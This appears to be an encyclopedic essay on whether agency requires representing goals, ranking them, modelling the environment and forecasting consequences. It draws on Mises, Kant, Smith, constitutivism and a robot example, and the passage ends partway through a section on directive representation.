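# Agency as a priori structure: representing goals, ranking them, and modelling the environment and the consequences of action

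## What the claim says and the terms it uses

In philosophy, an agent is a system that acts, rather than one to which things merely happen. In *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency*, Ferrero counts a hummingbird drinking nectar and a dog chasing a ball as acting, and a nosebleed as something that merely happens. Having effects is not enough for acting. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum point out in *Action* that a fire affects the log it burns but does not act in the sense that ants building a nest or a cat stalking a bird do. Philosophers of action try to explain this difference.

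Many philosophers and AI researchers answer that an agent needs a certain internal structure. Their lists differ, but four requirements recur. An agent

1. represents goals, a goal being a state of affairs at which a system directs its behaviour;
2. ranks its goals and selects among them;
3. represents its environment;
4. represents the consequences of its possible actions.

According to *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, who want to show that companies, churches and governments can be agents, require an agent to have beliefs, desires or preferences, and a capacity to process these and act on them. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, require more. They say an agent must build a model of the world, use it to evaluate alternative actions, and reliably perform the best one. Chai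 and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, cover the same ground with seven capacities, including learning and autonomy, but don't offer them as a definition. They treat each capacity as a matter of degree, so a sponge larva swimming towards the light or a robot vacuum cleaner has some claim to being an agent, though with low levels of these capacities.

The thesis is that a system that wholly lacks any one of the four capacities is not an agent, which is a stricter claim than Chai and Railton's. Some defenders of the thesis add that we can know this by reflection alone.

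### A maintenance robot

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that has to deal with a faulty machine. The robot can either repair the machine, which takes a fixed sequence of steps that must all succeed, or find an engineer and raise the alarm. It does better to look for an engineer if the repair is difficult, but may do better to attempt the repair if engineers are scarce.

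Suppose the robot meets all four requirements. It stores descriptions of two outcomes, a working machine and an informed engineer, and ranks the working machine higher because an engineer would take an hour to arrive. It has a map that shows the machine, the fault and the engineer's usual room. It uses the map to predict what would probably happen if it started the repair or went to the engineer's room, and then begins one of the two.

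Without goals, the robot can still forecast that the repair would probably succeed, but nothing inside it marks that outcome as the one to bring about. Its builders could wire it to start the repair whenever a warning light comes on. Its behaviour would then have a goal, in the sense that it tends towards a working machine, but the robot would not represent that goal. It could not take on a new goal without new wiring, and it might keep tightening bolts on a machine that already runs, unless the builders had provided for that case.

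Without a ranking, the robot has two goals and forecasts for both, but no way to choose between them. It may freeze, or walk halfway to the engineer and turn back to the machine. Shea gives a human example in *Representation and Agency*. A person who wants both food and social status has to trade one against the other in a fairly stable way, or each choice will undo the last. Sometimes a ranking is not enough. If a finished repair is the better outcome but the less likely one, the robot also needs a measure of how much better it is. A utility function provides this by assigning numbers to outcomes. Adlam and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to walk to campus or take the bus. The chance of rain is 0.8, getting wet counts for −10 and exercise for +5. Walking is then worth −5 in the rain and +5 in the dry. Its expected utility, the average of these values weighted by their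 probabilities, is 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. The bus is the rational choice if its expected utility is higher than that.

A robot with no representation of its environment might still have general information about what its actions do, for example that a new belt fixes a slipping drive, but it would have no information about which machine needs the belt or where the engineer is. It would succeed only by luck, or in a workshop whose layout happened to suit its routine.

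The last requirement, modelling the consequences of action, takes more than a map of the environment. A robot can have an accurate record of the broken belt and the engineer's room and still be unable to work out what would change if it replaced the belt. It could act on a fixed rule, such as "if the belt is broken, replace it". Adlam and colleagues report that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig classify such systems as "model-based reflex agents" and place them above "simple reflex agents" such as thermostats, which respond only to the current reading. Without forecasts, the robot cannot compare options before it tries them, though it may still do a great deal of useful work.

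In each of these cases the robot gets worse at its job, but it may still be an agent, just a poor one. Russell and Norvig use the word "agent" even for systems with very little of the structure. An argument for the thesis has to show that a system without the structure is not an agent at all.

### Representation

All four requirements involve representation. A representation is a state that stands for something and can be wrong or unfulfilled. The robot's record that the engineer is in her room is wrong if she has gone home. This record is a descriptive state, which carries information about how things are, as beliefs and percepts do. The robot's goal of a working machine is unfulfilled, rather than wrong, while the machine is broken. Goals like this are directive states, which shape what a system does. The usual examples are desires, intentions and motor commands. Whether every directive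 state is also a representation is a separate question.

Representing something differs from merely correlating with it because a representation can be wrong. A hot casing may correlate with a worn bearing, so an engineer can infer the wear from the heat, but the casing is not mistaken when the sun has heated it. *Naturalistic Representation* (1991) rejects both ways a philosopher might rule out error. One is to say that our representations determine reality and so cannot be wrong about it, which is an implausible theory of reality. The other is to say that reality guarantees our representations are correct, which is an implausible theory of mind and language.

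Requiring an agent to represent its goals is stronger than requiring it to behave purposively. Ferrero thinks agency requires some kind of purposiveness, and describes it by its observable signs. The agent persists, works around obstacles, and stops once it has reached the goal. Ferrero leaves open whether purposiveness also requires an internal representation of the goal. Instrumentalists and realists also disagree about what it takes to have a representation. Instrumentalists look to patterns of behaviour, while realists look to internal states of the right kind.

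### The standard conception of agency

The structural thesis owes much of its appeal to a picture of action that Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson established in 1957 and 1963. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* calls it the standard conception. One of its two core claims is that intentional action is more basic than action in general, in that an event is an action only if it is intentional under some description. Someone who turns on a light and so alerts a burglar has done both things, although only turning on the light was intentional. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who bumps into someone behind them. The bump is an action if it happened because the person intentionally jumped back from a car, but not if a dizzy spell caused it.

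The other claim is that acting intentionally is, at least typically, acting for a reason. In the early version, a reason consists of a desire for some end and a belief about how to reach it. Davidson added a causal account, now the standard theory, which requires the desire and belief to cause the movement in the right way. On this theory, an agent is a being whose functional organisation allows desires and beliefs to cause movements in this way.

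A philosopher who accepts the whole standard conception still needs further arguments to reach all four requirements. Desires look like represented goals, and beliefs about means look like represented consequences. But someone with a single desire and a single belief about how to satisfy it can act for a reason and has nothing to rank. A belief that this switch turns on that light also falls short of a world model, by which AI researchers mean information from which one could predict how the environment would change under each possible action.

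Rival theories include agent-causal theory, which holds that the agent, as a persisting substance, brings actions about, and volitionism, which traces actions to uncaused acts of will. Some proponents of these theories think an agent can start an action spontaneously, for no reason and with no prior intent, which would cast doubt on the requirement to represent goals. A more direct challenge comes from minimal agency, which Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues put forward in 2009. They define an agent as a unified entity, distinct from its surroundings, that does something by itself in accord with a goal or norm, and they think bacteria qualify without representing any goal. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, suggests that philosophers came to neglect such cases because they took human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it hard to give a positive account of anything simpler.

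One could treat the standard theory as an account of intentional agency only, and allow that there are more basic kinds. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University, proposed a scheme like this at a symposium held by the AI consortium IVADO in May 2026. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports that he distinguished minimal agency (goal-directed, adaptive behaviour), intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds reflection on those states). On Sebo's scheme, the four requirements would describe intentional agents, and the thesis that nothing else is an agent would be false. Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre, on the same panel, objected that AI systems pursue goals that people assign to them, whereas an agent in the philosophical sense pursues its own ends. The four requirements don't specify where goals must come from, so the maintenance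 robot does not fail them merely because somebody gave it its task.

Agency is separate from moral responsibility, consciousness and free will. Ferrero notes that a dog chasing someone is acting, though it would be inappropriate to hold it accountable. Adlam and colleagues frame their conditions to avoid presupposing any theory of free will. None of the four requirements includes consciousness, and Tegan Maharaj, an AI safety researcher at the same symposium, argued that the forms of agency that matter for safety and governance do not require it.

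### Necessary conditions and norms

A necessary condition is one that something requires, and a sufficient condition is one that is enough by itself. Water and oxygen are necessary for human life, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, and on the traditional definition, birth within the sound of the Bow Bells is both necessary and sufficient for being a Cockney. The thesis about agency is that each of the four requirements is necessary, which does not imply that they are jointly sufficient. If the maintenance robot's motors were permanently disconnected, it might still represent, rank and select, but it would never do anything. List and Pettit do regard their conditions as jointly sufficient, but those conditions include the capacity to act. An agent that lacked one of the four requirements would therefore refute the thesis,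 while a non-agent that met all of them would not.

The thesis is also constitutive, meaning that it concerns what makes something an agent at all, not what makes an agent good, rational or successful. Katsafanas (2018) explains the difference with chess in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons*. Someone who moves the pieces legally but isn't trying to achieve checkmate or even a draw is not playing chess, so that aim is part of what playing chess consists in. The aim gives rise to a norm only if we add the principle that whoever aims at something thereby has reason to do what promotes it. A player who blunders violates that norm but is still playing chess. Similarly, a robot that compares its two options and picks the worse one has reasoned badly, but a robot that has no means of comparing them is not an agent, if the thesis is right.

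Some versions of the requirements do not clearly separate being an agent from choosing well. Adlam and colleagues make maximising expected utility a condition of agency, though it looks like a norm of good choice. They require only the ability to maximise it reliably, not success every time. Even so, their definition would exclude a creature that could never do better than its second-best option, which most people would probably call an agent that makes bad decisions.

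The chess example also shows how a constitutive claim can survive apparent counterexamples. People sometimes play to lose, but Katsafanas replies that they are playing a variant of chess, or a more complex version in which another aim overrides the usual one. That reply seems reasonable for a game with written rules. Defenders of the four requirements make a similar reply, with less support, if they say that every organism that appears to be a counterexample is not really an agent.

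### Three strengths of the thesis

Philosophers call a claim a priori if we can be justified in believing it just by understanding it or thinking it through, and empirical if we need observation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Priori Justification and Knowledge* gives "all vixens are female" as an example of an a priori claim and "all vixens are cunning" as an example of an empirical one. An a priori claim need not be true by definition. We can know without looking that nothing is red all over and green all over at once, even though we can't turn that claim into a truth of logic by substituting synonyms. A priori justification is also fallible. Kant may have been justified a priori in believing that every event has a cause, which many physicists now reject. The thesis that agency has an a priori structure comes in at least three versions, which differ in strength.

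**True by the meaning of "agent".** On this reading, calling something an agent while denying that it represents goals is the same sort of mistake as calling something a male vixen. But "agent" has a less settled meaning than "vixen". Ferrero declines to define agency at the outset and quotes the philosopher Pamela Hieronymi, who calls it a term of art. O'Brien, in *Intentional agency*, suspects that we have few if any ideas about intentional agency before we start theorising. Anyone may stipulate that agents meet the four requirements, but that gives people who think bacteria are agents no reason to change their minds. To persuade them, a defender of the claim has to derive the requirements from something both sides accept, such as the difference between what a thing does and what happens to it.

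**Provable from stated assumptions.** Richens and colleagues prove that if a system is competent enough at a wide range of multi-step goals, then the rule by which it picks its actions determines an accurate predictive model of its environment. They assume that the system is competent, but not that it is rational. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, all reachable from one another and fully observed. The proof is a priori, but whether a given ant or robot satisfies its assumptions is an empirical question. The proof does not settle whether an incompetent system is an agent. It also takes goals as given, so it does not support the claim that an agent must represent its goals.

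**True of the agents we happen to know.** The evidence for a claim of this kind comes from studying people, animals and machines. Adlam and colleagues cite experiments by Kulakova and colleagues in which participants' sense of agency was strongest when they had alternative actions with distinct outcomes. Such results help explain how human agency works but leave open what else could be an agent.

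A constitutive claim does not have to be a priori. Many philosophers think that being H2O is what makes something water, but chemists had to discover that water is H2O. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) treats agency similarly. It takes a naturalist approach and proposes that the essential property of agents is the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of their actions.

It matters how strong a version of the thesis someone is defending, because a counterexample to one version may not refute another. If bacteria are agents and represent nothing, then the thesis is false both as a claim about what "agent" means and as a claim about the agents we know. The theorem would still hold, because it covers only systems that can reliably achieve a wide range of complex goals.

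## Arguments from the concept of action

One can defend the thesis without observing agents by working out what the concept of action involves. The economist Ludwig von Mises and the philosophers Immanuel Kant and Michael Smith argue this way, though none set out to prove the four requirements. Mises wanted a foundation for economics, Kant was explaining how reason can determine what people ought to do, and Smith was defending David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Their arguments give some support to the requirements about goals and consequences, but much less to those about ranking goals and modelling the environment.

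### Mises and praxeology

In *Human Action* (1949), Mises tries to ground economics in praxeology, a general deductive science of human action. He begins by defining human action as purposeful behaviour, as opposed to the body's involuntary responses. If someone swallows poison, for example, their organs react defensively, but the person can act by taking an antidote.

1. Someone who acts aims at an end. They feel some uneasiness about how things are, imagine a state that would suit them better, and expect that their behaviour can remove the uneasiness or at least relieve it.
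2. They use means to reach the end. Nothing is a means by nature. A thing becomes one when somebody plans to use it for an end and then does so.
3. Means are scarce. Nobody has to act to secure something that is available without limit.
4. Acting therefore involves choosing. Of two things that a person cannot have together, they take one and give up the other. The cost of the action is the value they attach to what they give up.
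5. Choosing one thing over another expresses a preference, so a person's wants form a scale of values.
6. Using means presupposes causality. A person who sees no causal relation between what they could do and what they want cannot act.

Mises applies this even to idleness. A person who puts up with something they could change has chosen to, and so is acting in his sense. Futerman and Block, in *A Praxeological Approach to Intentional Action*, credit him with deriving profit, loss and uncertainty from the same starting point.

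This supplies much of the structure. The imagined better state is a represented goal, since it may never come about. The person also expects their behaviour to have a certain result, and because they give something up to get it, they need some idea of what the alternative would have brought. Choosing means also involves beliefs about the environment. In a later chapter of *Human Action*, Mises points out that people once bought mandrake because they thought it could heal, and that economists have to explain its price by what the buyers believed. The buyers were wrong, which is possible only if they represented the plant as having some property. But a few beliefs about useful things fall far short of a world model.

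Mises denies that the scale of values exists apart from behaviour, although it looks like the ranking that the thesis requires. He calls such scales "nothing but an instrument for the interpretation of a man's acting". On this view, an observer can draw up a scale for anything that does one thing rather than another. If a maintenance robot starts a repair because its builders wired it to, the observer can write "repair" above "fetch the engineer", although nothing inside the robot compares the two. Mises also thinks the scale gives only an order. People can feel that one satisfaction is much greater than another, but nobody can measure by how much, so the scale falls short of a utility function.

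One can resist the argument by rejecting Mises's definition of action. He excludes newborn children, and he interprets animals as yielding to whichever impulse is strongest at the moment. Someone who thinks that a cat stalking a bird is acting can agree that deliberate human action has the structure he describes but deny that all action does. Mises would not necessarily object, since he restricts his science to human action and says that the human mind cannot know whether other beings think and act differently. So even if his argument is sound, it does not show that the actions of all possible agents have this structure.

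A critic can accept the definition and still question whether action requires imagining a better state. It is natural to say that ants build nests for a purpose, but it doesn't follow that an ant pictures the finished nest. Mises gives no argument that having an end requires picturing it.

### Objections to praxeology and the defenders' answers

*Praxeology* (2025), a critique in the journal *Philosophy of the Social Sciences*, argues that the axiom of purposeful action is either trivial or false. If "action" means purposeful behaviour, the axiom means only that purposeful behaviour is purposeful. One could "prove" that all dogs are green in the same way, by defining a dog as anything green. If the axiom is instead a claim about how people behave, psychology counts against it, because habits, impulses and automatic processes drive much of what people do.

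The psychological evidence counts more against Mises than against the four requirements. Mises equates purposeful behaviour with conscious behaviour, and the experiments that the critique cites mostly show people pursuing goals without being aware of it. The psychologists Ap Dijksterhuis and Henk Aarts, whose 2010 review it quotes, thought that goals guide almost all behaviour and that an active representation of a goal can steer someone who has no conscious intention to pursue it. This is compatible with the claim that agents represent goals, because the claim does not require the representation to be conscious.

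The critique's point about ants is harder to answer. If "purposeful" means only that something uses means to reach ends, an ant carrying food to its colony acts purposefully, as would some simple machines, and the ant reveals a strict preference by picking up one crumb and not another. If "purposeful" means more than this, for example that the actor is conscious or reflects on its aims, we need psychology to find out which creatures act. According to the critique, Mises is also inconsistent, because he insists that praxeology does not deal with the psychological events that lead to action, but then lists uneasiness, an image of a better state and an expectation as the prerequisites of acting.

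This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to deduce facts about markets from the axiom, but it is less serious for a claim about what agency consists in. It could be an a priori truth that agents represent goals and still an empirical question whether ants are agents, just as we know a priori that vixens are female but have to look at an animal to find out whether it is a vixen. Mises seems to have accepted something like this, since the critique reports that he conceded to his student Israel Kirzner that we learn by observation that other beings are purposeful. The thesis faces a different difficulty, which is that nearly everyone accepts that action is purposeful in the weak sense, but that sense doesn't imply any internal structure. The stronger sense does imply it, but people who think ants are agents have no reason to accept that sense as a definition.

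The step from choice to a scale of values is also weak. Murray Rothbard, who developed praxeology after Mises, held that every action reveals a strict preference because nobody could act on indifference. But a shopper who takes one of two identical tins has chosen without preferring either. According to the critique, small changes of context can also reverse people's choices. Rothbard could explain any reversal by supposing that the person's scale had changed in between. But the main reason for thinking that agents need a ranking was that it helps them carry out plans, and a scale that may last for only one choice does not help with that.

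Hans-Hermann Hoppe, another follower of Mises, answers that nobody can deny the axiom without contradicting themselves, because denying it is a purposeful action. The critique replies that one purposeful action does not show that all actions are purposeful, which seems right. It also argues that an AI system could produce a valid refutation of the axiom without having any purposes. This second reply is weaker, because it is disputed whether AI systems have purposes, and because Hoppe's argument concerns the act of denying something, not whether a text contains a valid argument. Hoppe shows at most that whoever argues has a goal. Bacteria don't argue, so his point leaves open whether they act without representing goals.

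Other defenders reject the demand for empirical support. Lopez and Esfeld (2025), writing before the critique appeared, hold that the methods of empirical science cannot reach human action, because we have to take a normative stance to identify behaviour as intentional action. If they are right, experiments on automatic behaviour do not tell us what action is. But the four requirements concern what goes on inside people, which an account of the stance we take towards them does not show. Polleit (2026), in *Thank You, Murray Rothbard, For Your Extreme "Defense of Extreme Apriorism"*, defends the uncompromising version of the method. The philosopher Alexander Linsbichler instead suggests fixing the scope of praxeology by convention. The critique describes this as more promising, but a convention would make the axiom a decision about what to study, which others need not make.

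### Kant's hypothetical imperative

Kant's argument, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), is shorter and assumes less about psychology. It concerns hypothetical imperatives, which are commands that apply to people who already have a particular end. Kant holds that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means to it that are in their power, so far as reason has a decisive influence on what they do. He calls this principle analytic as far as willing is concerned, meaning that we can find it by analysing the concept of willing.

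1. Willing an end is more than wishing for it. Someone can wish for sunshine and leave it at that, but to will something is to think of it as an effect that one will bring about oneself.
2. To think of oneself as bringing about an effect is to think of oneself as using the means to it.
3. So a rational person who wills an end, and knows that some available means is indispensable, also wills that means.

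In Kant's example from geometry, dividing a line into two equal parts by a reliable method requires drawing two intersecting arcs from its ends. We need mathematics to learn this, since no analysis of willing could reveal it. But if someone knows that this is the only way and fully wills the result, it is analytic that they also will to draw the arcs.

The argument connects a goal with a representation of what an action would achieve, but only for agents who have the relevant knowledge. It does not show that agents have this knowledge. Someone who resolves to find a cure for a disease surely has an end, even with no idea yet of how to find one. They will look for means, but they cannot yet represent an action that would produce the cure. Kant also treats it as a matter of definition, without argument, that willing an end involves representing it. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he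 defines the faculty of desire as the capacity to cause, by means of one's representations, the objects of those representations. A critic who thinks that bacteria have goals but no representations will reject the definition that the argument starts from.

The principle does not require more than one end, so it does not support ranking. Kant also doubts that people can rank their ends reliably. He says that everyone wants to be happy, but nobody can say definitely and consistently what they want. Someone who wants wealth may get anxiety and envy with it, and someone who wants a long life may get a long misery. He concludes that reason can advise people about happiness but cannot strictly command them.

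Objections to the argument usually focus on the qualification about reason. Suppose a smoker has decided to quit, knows that she has to throw away the cigarettes in her drawer, and leaves them there. If we keep the qualification, she wills the end but not the means, and is to that extent irrational. The principle then describes good agency rather than what it takes to be an agent. If we drop the qualification, she never really willed to quit. But then nobody could violate the principle, and it is hard to see how it could guide anyone. Christine Korsgaard raised this difficulty in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997).

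One possible answer is that an agent must follow the principle often enough, but not always. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, discusses theories on which only systematic failure to be guided by the requirements of rationality amounts to a loss of agency. On such theories the smoker is still an agent despite the lapse, but a creature whose ends never influenced what it did would not be one. This seems the best version of Kant's claim. It makes the boundary of agency vague, but the concept of action may well be vague too.

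### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith presented his argument in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and again in *The Moral Problem* (1994). It concerns motivating reasons, the psychological states that explain why someone acted. These differ from normative reasons, which would justify the action. A man who drinks petrol because he thinks it is gin has a motivating reason to drink it but, arguably, no normative reason.

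1. Having a motivating reason is, among other things, having a goal.
2. Having a goal is being in a state with which the world must fit.
3. Being in a state with which the world must fit is desiring.
4. So having a motivating reason is, among other things, desiring.

Like Davidson, Smith pairs the desire with a belief about how to fulfil it.

The idea of a state that the world must fit goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who described a man buying groceries from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the basket doesn't match the shopper's list, the mistake is in what he did, but if it doesn't match the detective's, the mistake is in the list. Desires resemble the shopper's list and beliefs the detective's. The "must" is metaphorical, since nothing requires the world to change when someone wants something, and Smith replaces it with a difference in what the two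 states tend to do. A belief that the door is shut tends to disappear when the person sees that it is open, whereas a desire that it be shut tends to persist and to dispose the person to shut it.

On this argument, an agent must have a goal and a belief about the consequences of one action. These must be different kinds of state, because an agent with only beliefs would revise them whenever the world changed and would never try to change the world. But Smith's account of desire is dispositional. To desire that the door be shut is to have a set of tendencies that include shutting it under suitable conditions. This leaves open whether some internal state represents the shut door. Without extra conditions, even a thermostat's setting nearly qualifies as a desire, since it stays the same while the room is cold and causes the heating to come on. Like the standard theory of action, the argument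 requires neither a ranking of goals nor a world model.

Critics have attacked the first premise with actions that seem to have no further goal. Rosalind Hursthouse, in *Arational Actions* (1991), discusses people who jump for joy or attack a photograph of someone they hate. They act intentionally, but not because they think it will achieve anything. Smith answers that the person who tears up the photograph wants to tear it up and believes that moving her hands in this way is tearing it up. This saves the premise by letting the action be its own goal, but the premise then establishes less, because the agent's belief about consequences need not extend beyond the movement.

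A larger literature concerns whether only desires have this direction of fit. Some philosophers think that a moral conviction can be both a belief that something is right and a motive to do it, a hybrid that J. E. J. Altham named a "besire". Smith replies that someone can have the belief without the motive. A depressed person, for example, may still believe that she ought to help her neighbours after losing all motivation to do so. The dispute matters a great deal for Hume's theory but little for the structure of agency, because a besire would still be a state that directs behaviour at a goal.

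The premise that matters most for agency is that having a goal means being in a state. People who attribute goals to bacteria may deny this, and hold that a goal can belong to an organism's behaviour as a whole, or to the way evolution shaped the organism, without any part of it representing the outcome. Smith can assume the premise because he is discussing people who act for reasons and plausibly have desires, but it is much less obvious for anything simpler.

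### Gewirth's step to moral rights

Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tries to derive much more from purposive action. He argues that someone who acts for a purpose must regard that purpose as good, at least by their own standards. They must therefore also regard freedom and well-being as necessary goods, since nobody can successfully pursue purposes without some of each. Gewirth concludes that every agent must claim a right to freedom and well-being, because denying this right would mean accepting that others may take away what the agent regards as necessary. Since the agent claims the right simply as someone with purposes, consistency requires granting it to everyone else who has purposes. Most critics attack the move from needing something to having a right to it. Bernard Williams objected that an agent can want others not to interfere, and resist those who do, without thinking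 that the interference is wrong. Two rivals for the last lifeboat place may each think "I must have it" without believing that the other has a duty to give way. Alasdair MacIntyre added that claims to rights make sense only where there are socially established rules, which purposive action does not presuppose. Deryck Beyleveld defended Gewirth at length in 1991, but the step remains disputed. The four requirements don't depend on it, since a creature could meet all of them without caring about anyone else.

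### The shmagency objection

Gewirth belongs to a broader tradition that looks for norms in the nature of agency. Constitutivists, such as Korsgaard and David Velleman, hold that some norms bind everyone who acts because being subject to them is part of what acting is. Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself as a unified agent, while Velleman holds that action aims at making sense to the person who performs it. David Enoch objected to this approach in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006). He imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whatever feature the constitutivist considers essential. If told that it isn't really an agent, the shmagent can reply that it is happy as it is and ask why it should care about being one.

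Enoch compares agency with chess. The aim of checkmate determines which move is correct, but it gives a player a reason to make that move only if she has a reason to play. In an example from Silverstein's *The Shmagency Question* (2015), a player should leave a building that is about to collapse, however good her next move would be. Enoch argues that, similarly, the norms of agency bind someone only if they have a reason to be an agent, and that the nature of agency cannot supply that reason. The objection does not depend on the details of any particular theory. Ferrero points out that a constitutivist could not avoid it by appealing to a wider category that includes both agents and shmagents, because someone could still ask what reason there is to belong to that category.

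Ferrero answers that agency, unlike chess, is inescapable. Whoever plays chess, or does anything else intentionally, is exercising agency. A chess player can also stop playing and ask whether chess is worth playing, but a person who asks whether agency is worthwhile is still weighing reasons, which only agents do. So a shmagent who demanded a reason to be an agent would already be one. Silverstein thinks this proves less than it seems to, since we escape agency whenever we fall asleep. A person can leave their office only by doing something in it, such as getting up from the chair, but that does not make the office inescapable.

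Silverstein instead distinguishes asking the question from inside agency and asking it from outside. An agent can sensibly ask whether to stop being one, for example by taking a general anaesthetic or by throwing himself on a grenade to save his comrades. He can use the norms of agency to answer, sometimes in favour of stopping. A being outside agency cannot ask for a reason to act, because reasons for action apply only to beings that can act for reasons. Saying that the shmagent wants a reason to "shmact" does not help. One could equally say that rocks perform "ractions", and nobody would think this raised a new question about what rocks ought to do.

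Leffler (2019), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, agrees that it would be self-defeating for an agent to become a shmagent, but thinks this standard reply overlooks shmagents that consider the matter from outside. He concludes that nobody has yet answered the objection. *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, by Hille Paakkunainen, argues instead that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if nobody had any reason to be an agent. Much of the disagreement depends on whether something can have reasons without being able to reason. If it can, a shmagent may have reasons that the nature of agency does not explain. If it can't, Silverstein's reply looks sound.

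The four requirements are about what agents are, not what anyone ought to do, so none of this refutes them. Enoch is even willing to grant constitutivists their accounts of agency. But his question has a descriptive counterpart. If a defender of the thesis says that bacteria and robots with fixed rules are only shmagents, a biologist or an engineer may ignore the distinction and go on studying how the bacteria find food or how the robots repair machines. The defender then has to explain why the distinction matters.

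Silverstein suggests in reply that if a feature is constitutive of agency, it explains the other interesting things about agents, so a being without it would not be very similar to an agent. A game with no board, no pieces and different rules would not be much like chess. This reply is fair if the defender can show that the four requirements explain that much. They may not, since an onlooker might not notice for weeks that the maintenance robot was following fixed rules and making no forecasts.

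Constitutivist arguments also risk equivocating on "agency". The agency that nobody can escape while asking for reasons is a modest ability to consider reasons and respond to them. A constitutivist who shows that this ability is inescapable has not thereby shown that agency includes a utility function or a detailed world model.

### A Kantian objection to agent foundations

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that seeks a general mathematical theory of agents. A forum post, *Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations*, treats it as the attempt to characterise agency in the abstract, and suggests how one might show that this cannot succeed. The author complains that progress in the field does not make its goal feel any closer, but that critics have no principled refutation either, and that people try, fail and give up. The author would welcome either a refutation or the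 discovery of unexplored directions.

The model is Kant's criticism of the proofs of God's existence in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. As the post presents it, Kant held that there are exactly three relevant concepts of God. One can define God without reference to any universe, as the set of all logical predicates. One can define God as the cause of the universe, whatever the universe is like. Or one can define God as the purpose behind the order that we seem to find in it. Kant argued that none of these concepts has enough content to support a valid proof. The author is interested only in the form of this argument, and describes it in four steps, which the post numbers 1, 2, 4 and 5:

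- **Step 1.** The concepts in question are definable, to some extent, without reference to specific facts about our universe.
- **Step 2.** There are different levels of abstraction from those facts, at which different definitions are possible.
- **Step 4.** It may be possible to show that one has listed all the levels and all the definitions.
- **Step 5.** It may be possible to show, for each level and definition, that the definition has too little content for the kind of proof that people are looking for.

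The post outlines a refutation but does not carry out the last two steps for agency. It splits agency into knowing the universe, which an "inductor" does, and acting in it, which an "intervener" does. The author asks whether every inductor is an intervener and vice versa, but does not answer. This is close to asking whether the third requirement, a representation of the environment, comes automatically with the capacity to act. The author admits that the list of concepts is far from complete and that it is unclear how anyone could be satisfied that it was. A note at the top describes the post as incoherent and in the middle of a major revision. The single comment defends the compatibility of free will with determinism and does not address the argument.

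The post's main comparison gives some reason to doubt that the plan would work. The post describes four levels at which one can define computation: what a Turing machine (an idealised computer) can produce, which complexity class a problem belongs to, what is feasible in our universe, and what a physical computer does. The most abstract level is enough to prove a substantial result, that Turing machines and the lambda calculus, a quite different formal system, can compute exactly the same functions. An abstract definition of agency might be equally fruitful. The theorem by Richens and colleagues, which derives a world model from competence, suggests that at least some results are possible with added assumptions about the environment.

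Kant himself provides a further disanalogy. The proofs he criticised were meant to establish that something exists, whereas the thesis about agency is conditional. Kant accepted that concepts have consequences. He says that it would be contradictory to accept a triangle and reject its three angles, but not to reject the triangle together with its angles. Likewise, it could be true that whatever lacks goals is not an agent, even though no analysis of the concept could show that bacteria, robots or people are agents.

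## What it takes to represent a goal

The arguments from the concept of action show at most that whatever acts has a goal in some sense, not that it represents one. To assess the first requirement, we need to separate three things:

- behaviour that tends towards an outcome;
- an internal state that causes such behaviour;
- an internal state that represents the outcome.

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, so its behaviour tends towards an outcome, but nothing inside the marble steers it there. With the heart and the motor neuron, something inside the body does cause a specific result. The heart's contractions send oxygen and nutrients around the body, and a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle contract when it fires. But it would still be odd to say that the heart commands the blood to deliver oxygen, or that the neuron's firing represents a contracted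 muscle.

A desire for water clearly represents something. It is a desire for water even when there is none nearby, and it may lead someone to turn on a tap, ask a waiter or dig a well. A thermostat's set point, which nearly counted as a desire on Smith's account, is harder to classify. We naturally say that a dial turned to 20 stands for a room at 20°C, but perhaps only because a manufacturer printed the number there for people to read.

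### Ward's criterion

Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a way to sort these cases. She starts from the philosopher William Ramsey's 2007 challenge to give the "job description" of a representation, meaning what a state has to do inside a system to count as a representation at all. What makes it represent one thing and not another is a separate question. Ramsey wanted an answer that fits the things we ordinarily call representations, such as maps and compass needles, without making representations too rare or too common. He thought scientists often made them too common by treating any state that reliably responds to something as a representation of it. The immune system reliably responds to infections, but we don't say it represents them.

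Nearly all of Ramsey's examples are descriptive states, and the usual answers to his challenge are also about descriptive states. Some philosophers say a state represents whatever it has the function of tracking. Others say it represents whatever it stands in for when the system reasons, or that a state represents a bagel only if it can occur when no bagel is there. Ward argues that none of these answers clearly applies to directive states. A desire for water, for example, does not have the function of tracking water.

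Everyday directive representations include blueprints, furniture assembly instructions and the footprints on the floor of an airport body scanner. A good account must exclude what Ward calls triggers, which are states that reliably bring about a specific behaviour and do nothing more. Her main examples are the heart's contractions and the motor neuron's firing.

To find the difference, Ward asks what calling a state a representation helps us explain. In perception, it helps us explain constancy. People see an object as the same size when it moves away from them, although the stimulation of their eyes changes. With directive states, it helps us explain how a system keeps achieving the same outcome when different conditions call for different behaviour. One state in a monkey's premotor cortex, a brain area that prepares movements, can lead the animal to grasp objects of various shapes and textures,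 using different fingers and starting from different positions. Someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. If a state prompted the same behaviour every time, we could explain its effects in simple causal terms, and calling it a representation would add nothing.

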